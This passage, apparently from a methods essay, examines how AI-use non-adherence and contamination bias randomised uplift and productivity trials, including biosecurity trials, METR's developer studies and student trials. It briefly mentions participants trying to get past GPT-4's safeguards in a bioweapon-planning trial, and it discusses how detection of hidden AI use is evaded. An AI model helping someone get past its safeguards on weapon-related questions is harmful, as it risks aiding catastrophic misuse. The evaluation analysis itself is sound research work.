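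OpenAI tracked the websites that participants visited and saved their messages to GPT-4. A "small but significant fraction" of the GPT-4 arm either never used the model or used nothing else. OpenAI did not adjust for this, reasoning that real attackers might also ignore a useful tool, but it acknowledged that the results may understate what GPT-4 can do. For example, if one expert in five had never used the model, the average gain among those who did would be about 1.1 points instead of 0.88.

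The students' smaller gain may be partly due to their version of GPT-4. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get past its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts'.

### What developers disclose

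AI developers publish the results of safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Few developers had run trials with people by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It did not list OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, which was by then eighteen months old.

Anthropic reported its trial in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had one of the two Claude models without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 per cent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent.

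The table compares what the four trials disclosed.

| Trial | Control condition | Monitoring | Reported AI use | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet, with AI forbidden | Log of the study's own platform; no check on other accounts | Share of messages by model; tasks without any AI use not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Internet, with disqualification for using AI | Live proctoring; screens watched and phones removed for experts; websites and messages recorded | AI arm: some never used GPT-4. Control arm: not reported | Number disqualified not reported |
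| Mouton and colleagues | Internet only | Chat and activity logs, interviews; no check for AI use by control teams in the main text | AI teams: described from logs and interviews. Control teams: not reported in the main text | Not reported in the main text |
| Anthropic | Basic internet resources | Not reported in the section on the trial | Not reported in the section on the trial | Not reported in the section on the trial |

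Outsiders can't tell from the section on the trial whether everyone in the Claude groups used Claude, or what stopped control participants from using another company's chatbot over two days. The researchers may have kept records that they didn't report, and Anthropic may well have logged every conversation with its own model.

Missing information about use also makes it harder to compare trials over time. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents its results as an update to RAND's finding of no significant difference, and notes that models had improved substantially since 2023. But Anthropic's participants also had models without safeguards, whereas RAND's logs contain many refusals. Some of the change in results between the two trials probably comes from participants getting answers they could use.

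### A ratio close to a risk threshold

According to Anthropic's card, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk. The trial measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

For Opus 4, a very small amount of non-use or contamination would have been enough to hide a ratio above 2.8. The table assumes that each group had ten people and that those who didn't follow their assignment were otherwise typical participants.

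| What happened | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone followed their assignment | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| One control participant secretly used AI | 20.8% | 63% | 3.0 |
| Two people in the Claude group never used it | 25% | 72.5% | 2.9 |
| One secret user and one non-user | 20.3% | 67.8% | 3.3 |

The second row is calculated as if the secret user got as much help as the Opus 4 group. A public chatbot with its safeguards on would probably have helped less. If it had helped only as much as Sonnet 4 did, the ratio would be 2.7, just under the threshold.

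Contamination and non-use both push the measured ratio towards the side of the threshold that a developer would prefer. Other problems, such as discouragement in the control group, could push it the other way. With groups this small, chance could also move the ratio by as much as the change shown in any row of the table.

The card focuses mainly on determined actors, who would presumably keep using a helpful model, so a trial with several non-users would understate the danger.

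The same reporting gaps matter much less for Sonnet 4. For its true ratio to be 2.8, either nearly four in ten control participants would have had to use AI secretly and gain as much from it as the Sonnet 4 group did, or about six in ten people in the Sonnet 4 group would have had to ignore the model. Both are hard to believe, even without a usage log.

No model could have reached the upper threshold of five times in this trial. The control group averaged 25 per cent, so even a perfect score in the Claude group would have given a ratio of only four. Contamination also lowers the highest possible ratio. If one in ten control participants had secretly used AI as good as Opus 4, the maximum would have been 4.8 without the cheating. The card gives an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the average scores, it was also impossible to meet,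 because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Anthropic judged 2.53 close enough to the 2.8 threshold that it could not rule out the higher level of risk, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes that decision as largely justified, even though it finds no strong evidence in existing evaluations that AI models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. A developer that relied on a ratio of 2.7 to justify releasing a model would have much more reason to publish its usage logs.

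## METR's trials with experienced software developers

Most of the biosecurity trials randomly assigned people to arms, but METR's programming trials randomly assigned tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list tasks they already planned to do on software they helped maintain, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. The average task took two hours.

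Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

This finding is about the AI tools of early 2025. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their projects unusually well, having worked on them for five years on average. Becker and colleagues say the result does not imply that later models would slow down the same developers.

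### A coin toss for every task

If METR had randomised people, it would have had eight developers in each arm, and one unusually fast person could have hidden the effect of AI. Randomising tasks avoids this, because each developer contributes tasks to both arms. The AI arm could still get harder tasks by chance, so the developers forecast how long each task would take before the coin toss, and the analysis adjusts for the forecast:

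log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 0.19. Without the adjustment, AI-allowed tasks took 34 per cent longer, partly because they were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

In this design, "complier" and "never-user" describe tasks instead of people, because a developer might ask the AI for help with an unfamiliar kind of test but not with a one-line fix to code she wrote herself. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, so the 19 per cent is the effect of being allowed to use AI.

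Randomising tasks has drawbacks. Something a developer learns from the AI on one task may help with a later task where AI is forbidden. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after randomisation, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they were fresh. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but could not rule it out. The design also requires every participant to do about half their tasks without AI, which became a much bigger problem in METR's next trial.

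### Screen recordings as evidence of use

The developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. METR had people with programming experience label 128 of the recordings, which covered 143 hours, or 29 per cent of the time the developers worked. The labellers divided each recording into activities, to within about ten seconds. They noted when a developer was writing a prompt, waiting for the AI, reading its output or tidying up its code, and whether the developer kept the result, which a chat log would not show.

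METR checked one in ten of the labellers' submissions and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing. It does not report how often the checks found mistakes. Labellers could see whether someone prompted an AI more easily than whether they were reading or thinking, so mistakes probably affected the breakdown of working time more than the counts of who used AI.

Developers did not prompt an AI in 16.4 per cent of the 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed tasks. The labellers found AI use in three of the 54 recordings of AI-forbidden tasks (about 6 per cent), and at least one of the three seems to have been an accident.

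Both figures depend on what counts as use. Developers had AI autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks, presumably including many where they never wrote a prompt. On tasks where AI was forbidden, they could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally.

The recordings are also not a random sample. The labellers started with the shorter ones, and many developers did not record small changes made after a colleague reviewed their code. Anyone who wanted to break the rules could have left the recorder off. The true rate of forbidden use may therefore be higher than 6 per cent.

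METR also had data from Cursor on 13 developers, including how many lines of code the AI suggested and how many the developer accepted. These data miss anything a developer asked on a chatbot's website, which a screen recording would show. The developers also kept notes on which models they used and answered questions at the end. Several said that being in the trial had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. A log can't show this overuse because it doesn't record how much the person would have used AI outside the trial.

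Developers reported their own working times, so the recordings also provided a check on the outcome. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 25 per cent by recording length and 24 per cent by self-report.

### How much non-adherence affected the estimate

Becker and colleagues concluded that non-adherence was too rare to explain the slowdown. The paper's text does not include an estimate for compliers or one that excludes the non-adherent tasks. But non-use and contamination would normally have made the slowdown look smaller, so they are a poor explanation for why a tool that saves time would appear to slow developers down.

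The published rates allow a rough estimate for compliers. The difference in use is 0.836 − 0.056 = 0.78. The complier formula works on differences, so it has to be applied to the logarithm of the time ratio:

log(1.19) ÷ 0.78 = 0.174 ÷ 0.78 = 0.223, and e^0.223 = 1.25

The slowdown among compliers would then be about 25 per cent, with an interval from about 3 to 52 per cent if the difference in use is treated as exact. This estimate is too high if autocomplete also slowed developers down, because the calculation attributes all of the delay to prompting. If every AI-allowed task counts as use, the difference in use rises to 0.94 and the estimate falls to 20 per cent. Either way, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty from only 246 tasks.

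The formula also assumes that the coin toss affected working time only through the use of AI. Some developers used Cursor when AI was allowed and a more familiar editor when AI was forbidden, so the unfamiliar editor might have slowed them down. But developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task were still 24 per cent slower with AI allowed.

METR also removed one developer for widespread cheating. Removing cheaters can bias a trial that randomises people, but this removal took the developer's tasks out of both arms, so the comparison among the remaining tasks was still fair. But it also excluded someone who was apparently unwilling to work without AI.

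### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable.

| Trial and participants | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
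| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the follow-up suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks had been left out of the trial. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

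Some of this had happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant, Ruby, writes that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. Another participant told METR afterwards that he would be unlikely to join a future trial because he did not want to give up AI on half his work. The estimated 19 per cent slowdown may therefore also exclude some of the tasks on which AI was most useful.

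METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put people off. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. For the same reason, the change from +19 to −18 per cent does not measure how much the tools improved. The ten returning developers were the ones still willing to work without AI, and they chose different tasks.

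### Why a log can't recover a withheld task

Contamination occurs when a developer uses AI on a task where it is forbidden. The task has already been assigned and is in the data, so a recording can show what happened and researchers can correct for it with the complier formula. They can't use the formula to correct for tasks that developers withhold from the study, because those tasks are never assigned and have no recorded time or usage log.

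Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her two hours without AI. AI would save 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 14.6 hours with it, a saving of 27 per cent. She submits only the six, because she doesn't want to do the other four without AI. She then follows every assignment, and the researchers record everything she does.

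Apart from chance, the trial will find a saving of 5 per cent. Since she followed every assignment, the difference in use is 1 and the complier estimate is also 5 per cent. Both figures are correct for the six tasks she submitted, but they are poor estimates of how much AI helps with her work, and better records of use would not improve them.

Tasks that developers submit but never finish cause a different problem. Researchers can count them, but they bias the comparison. If developers give up on the hardest tasks when AI is forbidden, the tasks they finish without it are easier, and AI looks less helpful than it was. In the follow-up, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. This was less of a concern in the first trial, because developers failed to finish similar numbers of tasks in each arm (seven with AI forbidden and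 six with it allowed), and those who finished everything still took 21 per cent longer with AI.

METR says its follow-up estimate is likely to be a lower bound on the true benefit. Whether it is depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial they were wrong about AI's overall effect, but they were better at ranking tasks by how much it would help. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving grew, and AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. It is therefore plausible that AI would have saved more time on the tasks developers withheld from the follow-up.

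An outside analysis of the follow-up data supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a time saving of 6 per cent across all the tasks, with 12 per cent on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5 per cent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled those AI had helped most, which raised the overall saving to 20 per cent. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large saving and says the method can't truly correct for missing data. The missing tasks could also be unlike any that developers submitted.

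Because these projects are open source, researchers could look up what the developers completed outside the trial and see what kinds of work they had withheld from it. The researchers would still not know how long that work would have taken without AI, which the trial was meant to measure.

### Changing the design

METR is considering several new designs. If researchers set fixed tasks, developers can't withhold any, but they would no longer be doing their own work, which was the main attraction of the first trial. If researchers assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks. But more developers would probably refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

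METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. This seems the most promising way to keep enthusiastic AI users in the trial, since giving up AI for a few days is much easier than giving it up on half of one's work for months. A short experiment would be less informative about long projects.

Researchers could also randomly forbid AI on one task in five instead of one in two, which would give developers less reason to stay away or hold tasks back. The trial would need about 56 per cent more tasks for the same precision, but that may be worthwhile if the extra tasks include those now missing from the trial.

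Other evidence doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it has no control group. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more value they created with AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Surveys in particular call for caution, because participants in the first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, includes no newer randomised trial of developers.

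### Measuring the use of agents

Even when developers agree to take part, newer tools make their use of AI harder to measure. An AI agent can carry out a long job by itself, editing files, running tests and correcting its own mistakes. In the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks from the first trial, developers spent only about 4 per cent of their time waiting for AI. By the follow-up, some would start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

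A developer might spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions for task A, where AI is allowed. The agent works for two hours while she does task B by hand, because AI is forbidden on it. Task A took ten minutes of her time but more than two hours by the clock. If she would have needed two hours to do it herself, AI saved over 90 per cent of her working time but no elapsed time. Developers in the first trial were told to report only the time they actively worked, which is the better rule here but is hard to follow when someone keeps switching between tasks. Checking on the agent may also slow her down on task B, making work without AI look slower than it is.

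Prompt counts are even less informative. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff who used the agent Claude Code in January 2026. In one session, a staff member sent two messages asking the agent to assess 23 software tools. An AI judge estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed 785 minutes for the same work. The paper estimated a 196-fold time saving, which implies about four minutes of the staff member's attention. Judged by prompt count, someone who sent an agent two prompts a day would appear to use AI lightly compared with participants in the wet-laboratory trial, even if the agent had done most of their work.

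A prompt count can also be too high. One METR staff member sometimes used a script that repeatedly sent the agent the same instructions, and the agent could keep running without doing any useful work. In some workflows, messages written by a model look the same in the log as messages typed by a person. METR checked 100 supposedly typed messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, but other researchers would need to check their own data.

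METR measured how long people spent with the agents by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was using several agents. With this method, a five-second message can add ten minutes to the total, and half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted. METR separately measured how many agents were running at once. The heaviest user averaged 2.3 main agents and 11.3 hours a day with Claude Code, and the lightest averaged about one agent and 1.3 hours.

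Staff who ran more agents at once also had larger estimated time savings, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR does not claim that running more agents caused the larger savings. It treats the estimates as soft upper bounds on productivity gains, because people use agents where they expect them to help, and sometimes for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The AI judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison.

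METR's staff may not be typical of developers. According to *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an analysis by the software vendor Jellyfish Research, 84 per cent of Claude Code users run no more than two agents at a time. Timing one task at a time may still work for many developers, but it is least reliable for the heaviest users, whom it is most important to measure accurately.

Researchers can still record whether someone used an agent at all, since giving it a single instruction counts as use. To measure how much the person used agents, researchers need at least the person's active time, the agents' running time and the number of agents running at once. They also need to know how much of the agents' work ended up in the finished product. In METR's first trial, labellers could judge this by watching whether developers kept the AI's code.

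The outcome measure may also have to change. METR suggests letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks that suit several agents. Researchers could then compare how much work people finish in a week with and without AI, and would not have to divide the hours between tasks. But they would have to judge the value of that work, because a developer with agents may finish many small jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

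## A coding-skills trial whose control group used AI

In METR's first trial, developers used AI on about 6 per cent of the recorded tasks where METR had forbidden it. Noncompliance was a much bigger problem in another programming trial, which recruited its participants online. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the control arm used AI.

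The participants had to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. They all used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio. After a warm-up without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. The AI arm had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. The control arm had only the written instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and their scores were used to measure learning.

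### Four pilots

| Pilot | Participants | Set-up | Control participants who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | First recruitment platform, five tasks | 35% |
| B | 107 | Same platform, stricter warnings | 25% |
| C | 20 | Second platform, with screen recording | None seen |
| D | 20 | Second platform, two tasks | None seen |

On the first platform, Shen and Tamkin detected AI use from the coding site's records, which showed participants copying the instructions and pasting in code. Some participants also admitted it. The records would not have revealed anyone who read answers off a phone and typed them in, so the true rates were probably higher.

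The fall from 35 to 25 per cent is weak evidence that the stricter warnings worked. If half of each pilot was in the control arm, the figures correspond to about 7 people in 20 and 13 in 53, a difference that chance could easily produce. In pilot B, participants used AI on both the quiz and the coding tasks. The first platform did not allow screen recording, so Shen and Tamkin moved to one that did.

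The recordings from pilots C and D showed no AI use in the control arm or on the quiz. But the platform and the recording changed together, so it is unclear whether the new participants were more honest or the recording deterred them from using AI. The two pilots together also had only about 20 control participants, and finding no violations in a group that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. Screen recordings would also miss any AI use on a phone.

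The recordings also showed faults in the test. In pilot C, participants scrolled between quiz questions to work out the answers, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because people with AI got through more tasks and so encountered more of the concepts in the quiz. In pilot D, only 60 per cent of the control arm finished in time, compared with 90 per cent of the AI arm. Several got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the main trial included hints about it.

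For the main trial, Shen and Tamkin kept the second platform and the recordings. Control participants signed a pledge not to use AI, and their instructions stressed the ban. Participants in the AI arm signed their own pledge, and their instructions encouraged them to use the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin don't report how many control participants broke the rule in the main trial. They had recordings of 51 of the 52 participants, including all 26 in the control group, and have published their notes on the recordings, so other researchers could check. Even if all 26 appeared to follow the rule, the true rate of rule-breaking could be as high as 11 per cent.

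The control group may also have seen AI answers through web search, because Shen and Tamkin don't mention turning off the AI summaries that search engines display. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a similar trial, disabled the AI features of Google search for the control group and blocked the main AI sites.

### What the AI arm did with the assistant

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI arm averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the control arm averaged 67 per cent. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap (P = 0.01). The AI arm finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

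The 25 recorded participants in the AI arm sent about 136 messages, or between five and six each on average. One sent 15, and some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions. Twenty-one asked for an explanation at least once, and 16 asked for code. Shen and Tamkin sorted the participants into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
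|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups cover 24 of the 26 people, so the trial may have had one or two complete non-users. The four lightest users described wrote most of their own code and asked the assistant only to clarify things. They were fairly fast and did well on the quiz. Defining use as "at least one prompt" would treat them the same as the four who had the assistant write everything.

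The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 33 per cent on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the control arm. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked only about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, so the scores don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. Anthropic also cautions that the analysis doesn't show that these ways of using the assistant caused the scores.

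### How much contamination could have hidden

If the main trial had been as contaminated as the pilots, it might well have missed the effect. Suppose that AI lowers the quiz score by 17 points, that everyone in the AI arm uses it, and that a share *c* of the control arm uses it too. The ITT is then

ITT = −17 × (1 − *c*)

The table applies this to the pilots' rates. Shen and Tamkin measured a standardised gap (the gap divided by the spread of individual scores) of 0.74.

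| Control participants using AI | Gap in quiz scores | Standardised gap | P value with 52 people | People needed for the original power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 points | 0.74 | 0.01 | 52 |
| 25% | 12.8 points | 0.55 | 0.05 | 92 |
| 35% | 11.1 points | 0.48 | 0.09 | 123 |

At the rate in pilot A, the trial would have needed more than twice as many people, and its result would no longer have been statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

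The calculation assumes that the rule-breakers would have scored as well as everyone else without AI, and that using it lowered their scores by the same 17 points. The second assumption is doubtful. Participants in pilot A copied the instructions into an AI and pasted back the results, which is closest to what the group that had the assistant write all the code did, and that group averaged 39 per cent. If 35 per cent of the control arm had scored 39 instead of 67, the gap would have shrunk to about 7 points.

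The calculation also assumes that nobody uses AI on the quiz, which was false in pilot B. Cheating raises quiz scores, so it can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which arm cheats. If a quarter of the control arm had used AI on the quiz and scored 90 per cent, the control average would have risen to about 73 and the gap to about 23 points. If a quarter of the AI arm had done this instead, the AI arm's average would have risen to 60 and the gap would have shrunk to about 7 points. Researchers who test learning therefore need to record AI use separately during the lesson and during the test.

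### Unsanctioned AI use among online workers

The violation rates on the first platform are similar to early estimates for online workers. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that AI had written 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 summaries. The instructions didn't forbid AI, so the figure indicates how tempting AI was, not how many people would break a rule against using it.

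Soon afterwards, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to prevent AI use in a larger experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave a similar task to 720 people on Prolific, a site designed for academic research. Without any restrictions, an estimated 27.6 per cent used AI. Directly asking people not to use it, with a warning about monitoring, reduced this to 24.0 per cent, and blocking copy and paste reduced it to 24.1 per cent. Combining these measures reduced it to 15.8 per cent.

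More recent estimates differ widely between sites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in mid-2025 and suspected AI use by 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on MTurk. The change of platform may therefore explain much of the improvement between Shen and Tamkin's second and third pilots.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of control participants in a randomised trial left the experiment's web page during the task. The researchers had direct evidence of AI use for 6 per cent of the control arm, and suspected another 7 per cent because their word counts had jumped as abruptly as those of people using the trial's assistant. Counting both groups as AI users, for a total of 13 per cent, they estimated that the difference in use between the arms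 was about 70 percentage points. That implies that roughly one in six people in the AI arm didn't use the assistant, so non-use weakened the comparison slightly more than contamination did. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by 0.70 would give an effect among compliers about 1.4 times as large.

### What each detection method misses

Pasting alone is a poor sign of AI use, though it is the most obvious one. Workers pasted text while writing 41 of the 46 MTurk summaries, but Veselovsky and colleagues attributed only 15 of those to AI using a stricter test. Many workers had just pasted phrases from the abstract. Xu and Malkin mainly looked for people who copied at least ten words of the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. This is more convincing, but without independent proof of who used AI, they couldn't measure how often the rule was wrong.

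Blocking paste removes this evidence. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something. The main study blocked copying and pasting, and 4.7 per cent of participants tried to do one or the other. The researchers still found identical nonsensical answers from people who had passed every check.

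Tab switching, or leaving the survey for another browser tab, gives more false alarms. Xu and Malkin's published accuracy figures imply that a rule based on frequent switching would have caught 24 of their 46 suspected AI users and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 153 people. These error rates are accurate only if their list of suspects is correct.

Text classifiers can do much better on the right task. Veselovsky and colleagues trained one on human and AI summaries of the same abstracts, and it correctly labelled 97 to 99 per cent of test examples. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only six of ten AI summaries. The custom classifier had the advantage of training on hundreds of examples from the same task. It would not work for multiple-choice answers or laboratory work, which leave no prose to classify.

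Researchers can also study typing rhythm, because people usually pause differently when composing than when copying. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reports reliable detection of copied writing this way. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic assessment, putting the gap between composing and copying at about 1.28 standard deviations. If scores for both kinds of typing follow bell curves of equal width, a rule that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest writers would catch only about 36 per cent of copiers.

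A second device defeats most of these methods, because the participant can photograph the question with a phone and type in the answer.

| Method | What remains if the participant uses a phone |
|---|---|
| Pasted text | Nothing |
| Tab switching | Nothing |
| Typing rhythm | A weak sign of copying, if the participant types out a long answer |
| Text classifier | The AI's style, unless the participant rewords the answer |
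| Screen recording | Perhaps a long pause followed by a finished answer |

Xu and Malkin doubt that many people would retype AI answers in a short survey, because retyping saves no time. The incentive is stronger in an uplift trial, where a participant may be stuck on a hard problem and one sentence of advice could be enough to help. Live supervision makes it harder to use AI on a hidden phone. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), for example, researchers watched students remotely with their cameras on and screens shared.

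Many participants won't admit to using AI when researchers ask them afterwards. Veselovsky and colleagues promised workers on Prolific that they would be paid regardless of their answer, and only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted using it. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including the five the researchers suspected.

A list experiment lets people admit something without identifying themselves. Each person sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true of them. Some lists include an extra statement about using AI, and the difference in average count between the longer and shorter lists estimates the share of people it applies to. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a survey of 2,500 people on Prolific. About a fifth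 of them answered the question directly, for comparison. The AI statement covered any AI help with any past study, including help that the rules allowed.

The method would suit uplift trials in one respect, because the complier formula uses only the share of control participants who used AI, so researchers wouldn't need to know which ones did. But it requires far more people than most trials have. The wet-laboratory trial had 76 control participants, so 38 would see each version of the list. If people's counts typically differed from the average by about one statement, the estimated share of AI users would have a margin of error of about 45 percentage points.

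## Trials with students: proctors, chat logs and tools left unused

Researchers have more control over students in a computer room than over workers at home. They can choose the machines, ask everyone to put their phones away and watch the screens. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did this with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. They posted proctors, saved the chat logs and later asked the students what they had used.

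### Three records of the same session

Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They then took a five-question test without AI or notes. About a week later they came back for a longer test and a second essay, again without AI.

The two arms worked in separate rooms, each with two proctors who marked any rule-breaking on a seating chart. Computers in the AI arm had a ChatGPT account already open in a browser tab. Students in this arm were instructed to study as they normally would for a college assignment, using AI if they usually did. Control students got the same instructions, except that they were not allowed to use AI.

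| Record | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a prompt from the ChatGPT account supplied | 68% | 1% |
| Reported using any AI tool | 62% | 2% |
| Reported using a tool other than ChatGPT | 4% | 2% |
| Share of essay text that a detector attributed to AI | 25% | 13% |

The figures for the AI arm are the control arm's averages plus the estimated effects of assignment, which adjust slightly for students' backgrounds.

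About a third of the AI arm didn't use AI, whether measured by the log or the survey, although more than 80 per cent of Middlebury students already used AI at the time. Frequent users of AI were about 33 percentage points more likely than other students to open ChatGPT in the session. Students who expected AI to improve their scores were no more likely to open ChatGPT than those who didn't.

The survey shows about six points less use than the log. In the VOICE trial, women claimed to have taken tablets that they hadn't, whereas these students seem to have forgotten or left out something they were allowed to do. The survey came a week after the session, so some probably forgot. But the definition of use could also explain most of the gap. The log counts anyone who sent at least one prompt, and 11 per cent of those users had only off-topic conversations, so they could truthfully have said that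 they hadn't used AI for the task. Without them, the log's figure falls to 61 per cent, almost the same as the survey's, though similar totals don't prove that the two records agree about each student.

The log and the survey differ more on what students did with the AI. According to the log, 57 per cent of the AI arm asked ChatGPT to explain a concept, but only 46 per cent reported doing so. The log also shows more drafting and editing than students reported. Contractor and Reyes interpret this as students underreporting text that AI wrote for them.

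The control arm's AI use is harder to determine. The log's 1 per cent is a single student, and the same table gives the control arm's average number of prompts as zero. The proctors' published counts cover the tests, not the 35 minutes of study. The best sign of possible hidden use is that Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, attributed 12.8 per cent of the control arm's writing to AI. A week later, when nobody was allowed AI, the figure for the same students was 4.0 per cent.

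If the false-alarm rate is about 4 per cent, something else must explain the other 8.8 points. Students in the AI arm who had ChatGPT do the work for them had 53.6 per cent of their text flagged. About 18 per cent of control students would have had to cheat in this way to produce the extra 8.8 points, which seems a lot for two proctors to miss. Some students may instead have copied from AI summaries in Google, which was open on the control computers, or from the formal introductory text that everyone received.

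### The estimates, and cheating on the test

Permission to use AI raised scores on the first test by 6.7 percentage points, from 56.3 per cent in the control arm. Measured against the spread of students' scores, this ITT is 0.27 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes also estimated the effect on compliers, with the chat log as the record of use:

0.27 ÷ 0.67 = 0.40 standard deviations, or about 10 percentage points

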